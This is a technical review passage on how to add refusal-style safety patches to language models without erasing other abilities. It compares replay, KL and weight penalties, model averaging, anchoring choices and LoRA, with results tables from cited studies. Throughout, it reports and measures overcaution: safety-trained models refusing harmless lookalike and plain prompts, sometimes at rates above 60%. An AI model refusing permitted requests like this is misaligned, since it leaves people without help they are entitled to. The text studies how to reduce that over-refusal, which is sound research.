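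Suppose that in the batch above, with $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the four new refusals start with an average loss of 3.2, because the model still answers those prompts, and the 12 replay examples average 0.5. The total is 3.7, nearly all of it from the patch. A few steps later, the loss on the refusals is down to 0.3, but refusal has spread to the four lookalikes and raised their loss from 0.5 to 2.0. The replay average is now $(4\times2.0+8\times0.5)/12=1.0$, and the total is 1.3. Lowering it further mostly requires the model to answer the lookalikes again. If the buffer had contained no lookalikes, the replay average would have stayed at 0.5, and the loss would not have penalized the spread.

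The loss averages new and old examples separately, so each example counts for more when its group is smaller. If a batch has ten new examples and one old one, the old one counts as much as the ten new ones combined, so a small buffer of old examples can have a large effect.

### What a later update tends to erase

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, showed that the order of training affects which skills a model forgets. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on two tasks, one after the other. One task was for ability and the other for safety. The ability tasks used school science or common-sense questions. The safety tasks involved recognizing toxic statements, avoiding social stereotypes, or responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. They ran nine pairs of tasks in both orders.

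When the safety task came first, the model lost between 1 and 47 points on it. When the ability task came first, which is the order that matters for a safety patch, the model lost about a point or less on it in six of the nine pairs, and 7, 9 and 17 points in the other three. The 7- and 9-point losses were on yes/no questions and erased most of the model's advantage over guessing, taking it from 61% to 54% and 52%.

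None of these safety tasks taught the model to refuse, so they are only a rough guide to refusal patches. They do suggest that the replay buffer should include data from earlier patches. After two of the three safety tasks, the loss curved more sharply around the model's weights than it did after the ability tasks. In the quadratic approximation used earlier for cumulative damage, that means a larger $H$, so the same change in the weights raises the loss more. However, after the ability training had eroded safety, a further round using only 5% of the original safety data nearly restored it.

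### How much of each ingredient

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general data in safety training from 10% to 60%. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model on this data mixed with 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests. The model refused 11 of 34 harmless prompts with 10% general data, 2 with 50%, and 4 with 60%. It refused all 16 harmful test prompts with up to 30% general data, and 14 or 15 of them with more. The team recommends about 40%. With so few prompts and one run per setting, the rise from 2 to 4 could easily be chance, but the drop from 11 to 2 probably isn't.

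This experiment came out of a mistake in an earlier version, where the team greatly expanded the set of refusals but kept the general data at 200 examples. The general data's share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. A developer who keeps adding patches to a fixed set of general data would gradually make the same mistake.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) has the cleanest comparison for lookalikes. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 1,200 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), paired with safe responses the model had written itself. In some runs, they alternated these with harmless prompts that use the same role-play and hypothetical framings. The jailbreaks and their order stayed the same, so only the added material differed. The table gives percentages.

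| Training data | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Random jailbreaks and lookalikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Hardest jailbreaks and lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |

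With random jailbreaks, the harmless lookalike prompts undid most of the over-refusal of similar prompts, but refusals of plain harmless prompts stayed at more than three times their starting level. This may be because the mix contained no plain harmless prompts. A replay buffer probably needs both kinds of prompt.

Very little pretraining text may be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They fitted the loss on pretraining text afterwards with

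$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}=\mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}}+\frac{A\,D^{\gamma}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\kappa}}+E$$

where $\mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of new tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are fitted constants. Adding pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger by a factor of $1+Bp$. For scientific papers, $B$ was 544 and $\kappa$ was 0.74, so a 1% share divides the middle term by $6.44^{0.74}$, or about 4. The team found that 1% largely prevented forgetting and did not make the models worse at the new material.

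That result concerns prediction of web text, which over-refusal need not affect, so pretraining text can't replace the lookalikes and general instructions.

### Stored answers or the old model's probabilities

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two replay terms in the loss by switching each on and off. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession (completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples per task. The replay buffer had 500 examples, of which 350 were harmful prompts with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with answers. The table shows percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders.

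| Replay signal | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, OR-Bench refused | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Old model's logits | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

The study is about protecting safety from later tasks, the reverse of protecting abilities from a safety patch. But the stored answers also worked as a safety patch on Mistral, cutting harmful answers from 52% to 1%, far below the original level. They also raised refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts from 13% to 66%, although only 350 of every 5,500 training examples were refusals. The rest included plenty of ordinary work on code, German news and science questions, which evidently did little to keep refusals from spreading.

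The buffer contained only harmful prompts that the original model already refused, yet training on refusals of those prompts changed its behaviour on many others. Each replayed refusal may therefore add to over-refusal. Matching the old model's logits looks like the safer way to preserve earlier patches. Developers could then train on written answers only for behaviour they want to change.

The mix of prompts in the buffer also mattered. When it held equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench was 11 to 15 points lower in the two task orders tested, but its rate of harmful answers was 1 to 6 points higher. Scores on the three tasks barely differed between methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the over-refusal.

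Logit matching looks much better in *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025). The team gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then trained it on one new task using six continual-learning methods. The replay methods used a buffer 5% the size of the new data.

| Method | Type | Harmful answers after arithmetic | Arithmetic solved | Harmful answers after coding | Coding solved |
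|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | Replay of logits | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | Replay of answers | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | Replay of gradients | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | Regularization | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Regularization | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
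| MagMax | Merging | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

Refresh learning adds a small unlearning step before each training step. A-GEM uses the buffer only to compute a gradient, then removes any part of the new task's gradient that opposes the buffer's gradient, the same projection that *SAVeR²* applies to safety and reasoning. All three replay methods kept harmful answers below 1% on these two tasks. The 2- to 3-point losses in arithmetic are hard to distinguish from chance because the test had only 500 problems.

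Dark experience replay is the logit-matching method that left Mistral giving harmful answers 47% of the time. Alssum and colleagues' result differs mostly because of the starting model. Matching old logits preserves a model's faults as well as its strengths, and the original Mistral complied with half of all harmful requests, whereas Alssum and colleagues matched a model that had just been through safety training.

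Even a buffer of 50 examples did nearly as well as one of 250. In a harder test, in which a tenth of the new arithmetic data was harmful, harmful answers rose only from 2.3% to 3.5% with the smaller buffer. Fifty helpful examples seem unlikely to protect helpfulness from a safety patch, because helpfulness covers thousands of unrelated abilities, while refusing harmful requests is a fairly uniform behaviour that a few dozen examples can represent. The Portuguese experiment needed general data for 40–50% of the mix. Replay had a side effect here too, as the model in the harder test refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

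### Filtering the new data instead

A developer without a buffer can try to leave out the new examples that do the most damage. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the size of the gradient each new example produces and trained only on the 20% of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median size. They applied this to three models over four tasks: general instructions, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension.

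| Model | Harmful answers, all data | Random fifth | Selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

The random fifth is the important comparison, since training on less data reduces forgetting by itself. Selection did better than the random fifth on all three models, although the results varied a lot between training stages. Selection also reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 18.5 points to 4.3 on Qwen3-4B, but not on Llama. The method uses 51% more compute.

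Filtering out examples that produce large gradients would probably fail if applied directly to a safety patch. When the model still answers a request, it assigns a low probability to refusing, so training on a refusal tends to produce a large gradient. The filter would therefore remove much of the patch. A developer could instead write several safe responses to each prompt and keep one that produces a moderate gradient. That would fit the finding that safety data reduces reasoning ability less when the model has rewritten it in its own words, but Bach and colleagues did not test this approach.

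### Replay data that the model writes itself

Most developers who patch an open model don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that the model can supply a substitute. They attribute forgetting to drift on the pretraining distribution: the model's predictions change on the kind of text it originally learned from. To prevent this, they freeze a copy of the model, $\pi_0$, have it generate text, and penalize the KL divergence between the copy and the model in training:

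$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\big[\log\pi_0(x)-\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term inside the brackets doesn't depend on $\theta$, so ordinary training on the copy's own text, which raises $\log\pi_\theta(x)$, lowers the divergence on average. Computing the divergence from the full set of token probabilities gives a less noisy signal than training on the sampled tokens alone.

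In their largest test, the team trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To generate replay text, they gave the frozen model only the marker that opens a document. Its output included the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script. With the KL penalty on this text, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

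Real text from the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3, worked equally well with the KL penalty. But with ordinary next-token training, it caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn the style of unfamiliar text. A developer who fills a replay buffer with another model's answers may have the same problem.

Most of the experiments used models of 46 million parameters or fewer, so the Verilog test is the main evidence for models of the size people use. One model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve its Spanish without losing some English, even with replay, apparently because it had no spare capacity. Refusals take up little capacity, so this limit should matter less for safety patches than for new languages.

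Text generated from a bare opening marker also contains few replies to users, which is where over-refusal occurs. For a patch, the developer therefore has to supply prompts and let the old model answer them. *GR-SAP* (2026) does this to preserve safety when the original safety data is unavailable. The same approach could produce everyday answers to train on alongside a patch, to help preserve the model's ordinary behavior.

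### Gaps, growth and conflicting policies

Replay protects only what the buffer represents. The 20,000 general chats in the safety training by Wang and colleagues, for example, did not prevent a decline in school arithmetic. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the amount of replay automatically, adding more when the loss on old text rises above its original level, but it can react only to forgetting that shows up in that text. Replay can also protect accuracy without protecting other properties, as happened with the coverage of prediction sets. The refusals in a buffer also leave some kinds of risk uncovered. In *DataRx* (2026), adding more safety examples sometimes made attacks more successful, possibly because the model overfitted to the few kinds of risk those examples covered.

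As patches accumulate, the buffer also has to grow or keep fewer examples of each one. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of robot control, divides a fixed budget equally, so after $N$ tasks the buffer keeps $0.2/N$ of each task's data. With 50 patches of 1,000 examples, that would leave four examples per patch, too few to cover many rewordings. Keeping 100 from each would mean 5,000 old refusals, and the developer would need several thousand helpful examples to balance them. If the buffer kept every patch in full, the developer would in effect be retraining on all of them together.

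Old patches can also contradict new policy. Suppose an early patch taught the model to refuse all questions about mixing cleaning products, and the developer later decides that the model should answer those about safety. If the buffer still holds ten of the old refusals, and the new patch adds ten equally weighted answers to nearly identical prompts, the loss is lowest when the model refuses half the time. A move from refusals to partial answers, like OpenAI's, would make a whole buffer of stock refusals outdated.

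Developers can prevent this by recording which policy each stored example follows, then rewriting or deleting the outdated ones. Old logits are harder to correct because nobody can edit them by hand. In the factorial experiment, Llama trained with logit matching still refused 75% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, close to its starting rate. To fix this, the developer has to remove the affected prompts from the logit-matching set and train on new written answers to them.

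## Regularization: limiting how far the model moves

Regularization adds a penalty that grows as the updated model moves away from the old one, whereas replay protects an old ability by continuing to train on it. A developer can measure the model's movement in its weights or in its outputs. The choice affects what they have to store, which prompts they need and how much protection they get.

### Penalizing changes to the weights

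The simplest weight penalty adds up the squares of all the changes, which treats every weight alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) charges more for changing the weights that old abilities depend on. *EWGN* (2025) compares it to a set of springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs for the more important weights. For a patch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

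where $\theta^*$ is the old set of weights, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty and $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$. To estimate $F_i$, the developer runs the old model on examples of what it should keep doing, computes the gradient of the loss for each weight, and averages the square.

Suppose a model has two weights, and a patch works fully when the changes to them, $d_1$ and $d_2$, add up to 1. The patch loss is $\tfrac12(1-d_1-d_2)^2$. Arithmetic is nine times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second ($F_1=9$, $F_2=1$), so the damage to arithmetic is roughly $\tfrac12(9d_1^2+d_2^2)$.

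| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Share of the patch learned | Damage to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 1/9 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 91% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 53% | 0.12 |

Without a penalty, training changes both weights equally. A weak penalty shifts most of the change to the second weight, which prevents 70% of the damage, but the model learns 9% less of the patch. A penalty nine times as strong mostly just stops the model from learning the patch.

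EWC uses the earlier quadratic approximation of cumulative damage, but reduces the Hessian to one importance score per weight. It therefore ignores interactions between weights, and the scores become less accurate as the model moves. The scores also reflect only the examples used to compute them. If those examples include no harmless lookalikes, EWC may let the weights that control answers to lookalikes change freely.

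*Act on What You See* (2026) uses EWC while adding a safety behaviour to a trained model, as a safety patch does, though this model steers a robot. The developers first trained it to navigate around people, then to slow down or stop before a collision, with EWC protecting the earlier behaviour. They computed importance only on safe scenes, where the robot should carry on as before. The bleach patch equivalent would be computing importance on questions about cleaning safety.

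Results with language models are less encouraging. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, EWC only partly preserved a model's safety during training on arithmetic. It preserved safety better during training on coding, but the model then solved far fewer coding problems, a result similar to the last row of the table.

### Penalizing changes to the outputs

Very different weights can produce the same outputs, and a small change to a few weights can alter many outputs. A KL penalty avoids this problem by comparing the outputs themselves. During reinforcement learning, the program can estimate the divergence from the tokens that the model samples. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, average the following quantity over tokens:

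$$r_t-\log r_t-1,\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The penalty for a token is zero when the old and new models give it the same probability and positive otherwise. A token whose probability rises from 40% to 50% adds 0.02, while one that rises from 1% to 50% adds 2.9.

Distillation trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs on chosen prompts. The logit matching described under replay is one form of it. Another, learning without forgetting, uses only the new task's prompts. In the version by Alssum and colleagues, the penalty is

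$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new data}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $h$ is the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its token probabilities. This protected safety well in their tests and needs no stored safety data. But it suits a refusal patch badly, because the patch's own prompts are the ones on which the old model behaves wrongly. A penalty there opposes the patch. The developer has to apply it to lookalikes and everyday prompts instead.

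| Penalty | What the developer stores | Old data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight change | The old weights | None |
| EWC | The old weights and an importance score for each | A sample, used once before the patch |
| KL penalty in reinforcement learning | The old model, which runs during training | None |
| Distillation on other prompts | The old model or its saved outputs | Prompts, but no written answers |

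For a model with 7 billion parameters, EWC on all the weights requires storing 14 billion extra numbers. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that limiting changes to only the weights or only the internal activations is not enough, so they limit both. They were protecting safety from later fine-tuning, but their argument also applies to protecting abilities and calibration from safety patching.

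### Model averaging and the 2023 comparison

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of these methods, trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote several responses to every prompt and was then trained on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

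Lin and colleagues tried early stopping, two weight penalties, LoRA, distillation, replay and a KL penalty. These methods reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. The best trade-off usually came from model averaging, which needs no extra training. The developer simply mixes the weights from before and after the update:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

A rough calculation shows why averaging might help a refusal patch. Suppose the patch raises the chance of refusing the bleach recipe from 1% to 99%, and a safety question from 1% to 20%. If the log-odds of refusal change in proportion to $\alpha$, then at $\alpha=0.8$ the model refuses the recipe 94% of the time and the safety question 12% of the time. At $\alpha=0.5$ it refuses the safety question only 5% of the time, but gives out the recipe half the time. Since averaging takes seconds, a developer can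 test several values of $\alpha$.

In 2023, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues attributed this to low coverage, because the sample contained only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. In later results, a 1% share of pretraining text largely prevented forgetting, which suggests that low coverage matters less than they thought, at least for predicting ordinary text.

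Averaging the old and new weights has worked better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, which raised its AIME score from 32.7 to 56.4 but cut its score on logic puzzles from 81.6 to 74.5. An equal mix of the two sets of weights brought the logic score back up to 76.4. Keeping only the 16 strongest directions of the change in each weight matrix, at half strength, raised it to 79.4 but lowered the AIME score to 50.2.

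The biggest change since 2023 is where researchers look for the cause of forgetting. The comparison tested which penalty worked best on fixed training data. More recent work examines how far training on the data moves the model in the first place.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, dozens of times with different settings. Some runs used SFT, and others used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them.

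They then looked for a number that would predict the loss whatever the training method. The best was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

the divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained one on prompts from the new task. A developer can compute it without any old data. A curve fitted to this number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. For the classifier, importance-weighted change in the weights, which is what EWC penalizes, explained only 58%.

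Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test cause and effect. Its new task was to label pictures of digits, with any even digit accepted for an even number. Many different labellings were therefore fully correct, and SFT on an arbitrary one can move the model far from its original predictions. The researchers calculated which correct labelling was closest to those predictions and trained the model on it with SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore cause little forgetting if the training labels are chosen to stay close to the model's original predictions.

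*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a looser relationship. Across its models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The table shows three ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | KL from the starting model | Points lost on other tasks |
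|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with its own earlier answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU, with a 70-billion-parameter model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, by reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The puzzle result may not be comparable with the others. If the divergence figures are totals over whole responses, as their size suggests, longer responses will have larger figures. Chen and colleagues also estimated each figure from only 100 examples. But the two MMLU runs used the same questions, and the run with the larger divergence had the smaller loss.

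Both teams agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. When Llama-3.1-8B learned MMLU from a larger model's answers, it lost 38.5 points on other tasks, some of which tested safety, but it lost nothing with reinforcement learning. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most runs, so Chen and colleagues credit the on-policy data. SFT had much of the same benefit when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass over the data, but answers written once, before training, weren't enough.

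That last result seems to conflict with the experiments by Lee and colleagues, where a model trained on refusals it had written in advance and lost almost no reasoning ability. But they used LoRA, and a refusal is probably much easier to learn than an arithmetic puzzle. Even on-policy data doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. The model in the 2023 comparison trained on its own latest responses throughout and still got worse at translation.

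Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against relying on the new task alone, in *OPDArena*. They trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and measured how much the models' predictions changed on mathematics and on seven unrelated tests. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The figures here are for Qwen2.5-7B, in hundredths of a nat (the natural-logarithm unit of divergence).

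| Training | Change on mathematics | Change elsewhere | Accuracy elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.70 | 2.63 | −4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.06 | 0.34 | +0.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | −2.7 |

Distillation from the other model produced by far the smallest change on mathematics, but it lowered scores elsewhere by 2.7 points, while reinforcement learning did not lower them. Xu and colleagues found that change outside the target subject tracked forgetting more consistently than change inside it. This is partly because they measured the outside change on the same tests as the forgetting, which is also a good reason for developers to measure it.

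### Self-distillation and its limits

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each response. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get on-policy training from written examples instead. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a good sample answer $c$ in its prompt. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's:

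$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

(In practice, they found the KL divergence in the opposite direction worked better.) Fu and colleagues' on-policy safety training has the same design, but uses an instruction to be safe instead of the sample answer.

On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them when shown the sample answers. The model shown the answers served as the teacher, and it diverged from the original model by only 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. When one model learned three skills in a row, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, whereas SFT eroded them. Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the sample answers, and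 it worked poorly for teaching large changes in how a model responds.

A more serious problem appeared with longer sequences of tasks. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using a related method in which the teacher is given feedback or a solution. The mathematics score fell from 56.4 after the first stage to 34.4 at the end, and tool use ended at 9.9, down from 48.9 before training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, scores improved more slowly but finished above their starting levels in every category. A teacher that has been given the solution favours one way of writing it, so the student changes more than it needs to in order to answer correctly.

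The damage was worst on tests partly related to the training data. Training on mathematics lowered the score on graduate science questions from 62.9 to 58.7, while scores mostly improved on tests that were very similar to the training data or very different from it. Harmless requests that resemble a patch's target are also partly related to it, so they may be similarly vulnerable.

For reasoning models, the effect of self-distillation depends heavily on what the teacher sees. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on competition mathematics, and all five got worse after self-distillation from full solutions. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. The trained models backtracked less and checked their work less, presumably because a teacher that already has the solution doesn't need to do either. Showing the teacher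 only the final answer did less harm. An instruction to be safe reveals even less about the right answer, which may be why reasoning scores barely fell in the experiments by Fu and colleagues.

### Patching a model that never refuses

On-policy training can reinforce a refusal only if the model sometimes produces one. Let $p$ be the probability that the unpatched model refuses a target prompt. Of the models that always refuse that prompt, the one closest to the unpatched model keeps the relative probabilities of the refusals the same and gives every other response zero probability. Each refusal becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the divergence from the unpatched model, averaged over the new model's responses, is $\log(1/p)$.

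| Chance of refusing before the patch | Smallest possible KL, in nats | Chance of a refusal in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 97% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.6% |

If all 16 responses comply, they all get the same reward, which gives common forms of reinforcement learning no training signal. The model also has to move farther. In a simple simulation, Chen and colleagues found that even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the target was far from the starting point.

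Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, studied a similar difficulty in 1,200 training runs. Some tasks contradicted what the model already did, such as arithmetic in base 9 with no mention of the base. On these tasks, training on responses from the teacher, which had seen the reference answer, gave a median of 8 points more accuracy than training on the student's own responses. General ability differed by under a point between the two. SFT usually gave the best results on the new task, but when it did, it also reduced general ability by 3 to 21 points.

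A patch for a request that the model readily answers resembles those contradictory tasks. The developer can start with SFT on refusals that the model writes when told to refuse, as Lee and colleagues did, then switch to on-policy training once the model refuses a fair share of the time.

A small divergence on the target prompts is weak evidence about how a patch affects responses to similar prompts. For example, two patches might both raise refusals of the bleach recipe from 20% to 100%, with the same KL of 1.6, but one might leave refusals of safety questions at 2% while the other raises them to 60%. Only measuring refusals on the safety questions would reveal this difference.

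An average over general prompts could miss the difference too. If the model's refusal rate on a prompt rises from 2% to 60%, the divergence is 0.81 nats, counting only whether it refuses. If this happens on ten safety questions in a set of 1,000 test prompts, they add only 0.008 nats to the average. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes the same objection to average penalties that protect safety during later fine-tuning, and proposes limiting the share of examples that get worse. For a patch, the developer could set a separate limit for lookalikes, such as allowing the model to switch from answering to refusing on no more than 2% of them.

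### Which version to anchor to

With a chain of patches, the developer has to choose which earlier model the penalty is measured from. Suppose each of 50 patches is allowed to move the model by a KL of 0.01 from the previous version. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance, so it adds up in the same way as the losses of ability. The total could reach about 0.5 if the patches move the model in unrelated directions, and far more if they all move it in the same direction, even though no single step would look alarming. A penalty measured from the original model applies to the total distance, so it resists further drift.

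Sabbaghi and colleagues gave safety training to five models with up to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on school arithmetic with many different settings. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the models moved away from their starting points, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token. The larger models degraded less. That threshold comes from one kind of fine-tuning and may not apply to safety patches, but a chain of patches could plausibly reach it even if each patch stays far below it.

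The original model still gives out the bleach recipe, so a penalty for moving away from it can undo the first patch. In the two-weight example, that patch moved the second weight by 0.82. If the next patch needs to change only a third weight, and its training data contain no examples from the first patch, the loss is lowest when the second weight returns to its original value. Anchoring to the latest version avoids this but preserves every side effect of the patches so far.

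One solution is to use different anchors for different prompts. The penalty can compare the model with the original on everyday prompts and lookalikes, because the original answered them properly. It can compare the model with the latest version on requests that earlier patches covered, because that version refuses them. This requires an output penalty, since a weight penalty cannot vary by prompt.

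In the closest experiment on anchors, Guo, Bi and colleagues (*When Should the Teacher Move?*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions using self-distillation and varied how often the student's weights replaced the teacher's.

| Teacher | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced every 2 steps | 0.225 | Not tested |
| Never replaced | 0.697 | Not tested |
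| Moved 4% towards the student at every step | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| Replaced every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0 |
| Replaced only after passing checks | Not tested | 0.806 |

Replacing the teacher at every step made responses grow so long that the team stopped the run. Replacing it every 50 steps looked best at first, but the model had collapsed by step 189. One scheduled replacement had apparently copied the student while it was performing badly, and the new teacher then kept reinforcing the fault. Updating the teacher gradually avoided a collapse, but accuracy peaked at 0.798 and then fell. In the most successful version, the teacher changed only if enough steps had passed, the reward had risen since the last change, and no responses had become unusually long. The teacher changed three times in 300 steps.

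These were steps within one training run, and the teacher was a target to imitate as well as an anchor, so the numbers don't apply to a series of patches. Automatic replacement is still a risk, because a developer who makes each patched model the reference for the next one can preserve a fault that a short test missed. It is safer to change the reference only after the new version has matched the original on ability, lookalikes and calibration, and to keep the original for later comparisons.

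## Parameter isolation: limiting which weights change

Parameter isolation prevents some changes to a model's weights, whereas regularization only discourages large ones. A developer might restrict a patch to training a small add-on, changing selected weights, moving the weights along certain directions, or keeping changes within fixed limits. This keeps the patch narrow if the permitted changes are enough to teach the refusal and have little effect on how the model responds to harmless prompts.

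### Low-rank updates

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes a matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is usually small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, a rank of 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

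At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$. For an input $x$, the output of the matrix changes by

$$\alpha\, b\,(a\cdot x)$$

The patch pushes the output along the same direction, $b$, for every input, and the input determines only how far. That suits a refusal patch if the model already represents harmfulness along roughly one direction. The patch isn't necessarily narrow, because nearly every input has at least a small component along $a$, and the formula doesn't limit the length of $b$.

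Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on DirectRefusal, the dataset that halved the reasoning score of s1.1-32B. They trained three distilled DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and compared training all the weights with applying rank-1 LoRA to the MLP layers, which process each token's activations separately. On 310 harmful questions, LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did. Full training lowered the models' scores in mathematics, science and coding, whereas LoRA kept them close to the original scores. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding and the 8-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at competition mathematics.

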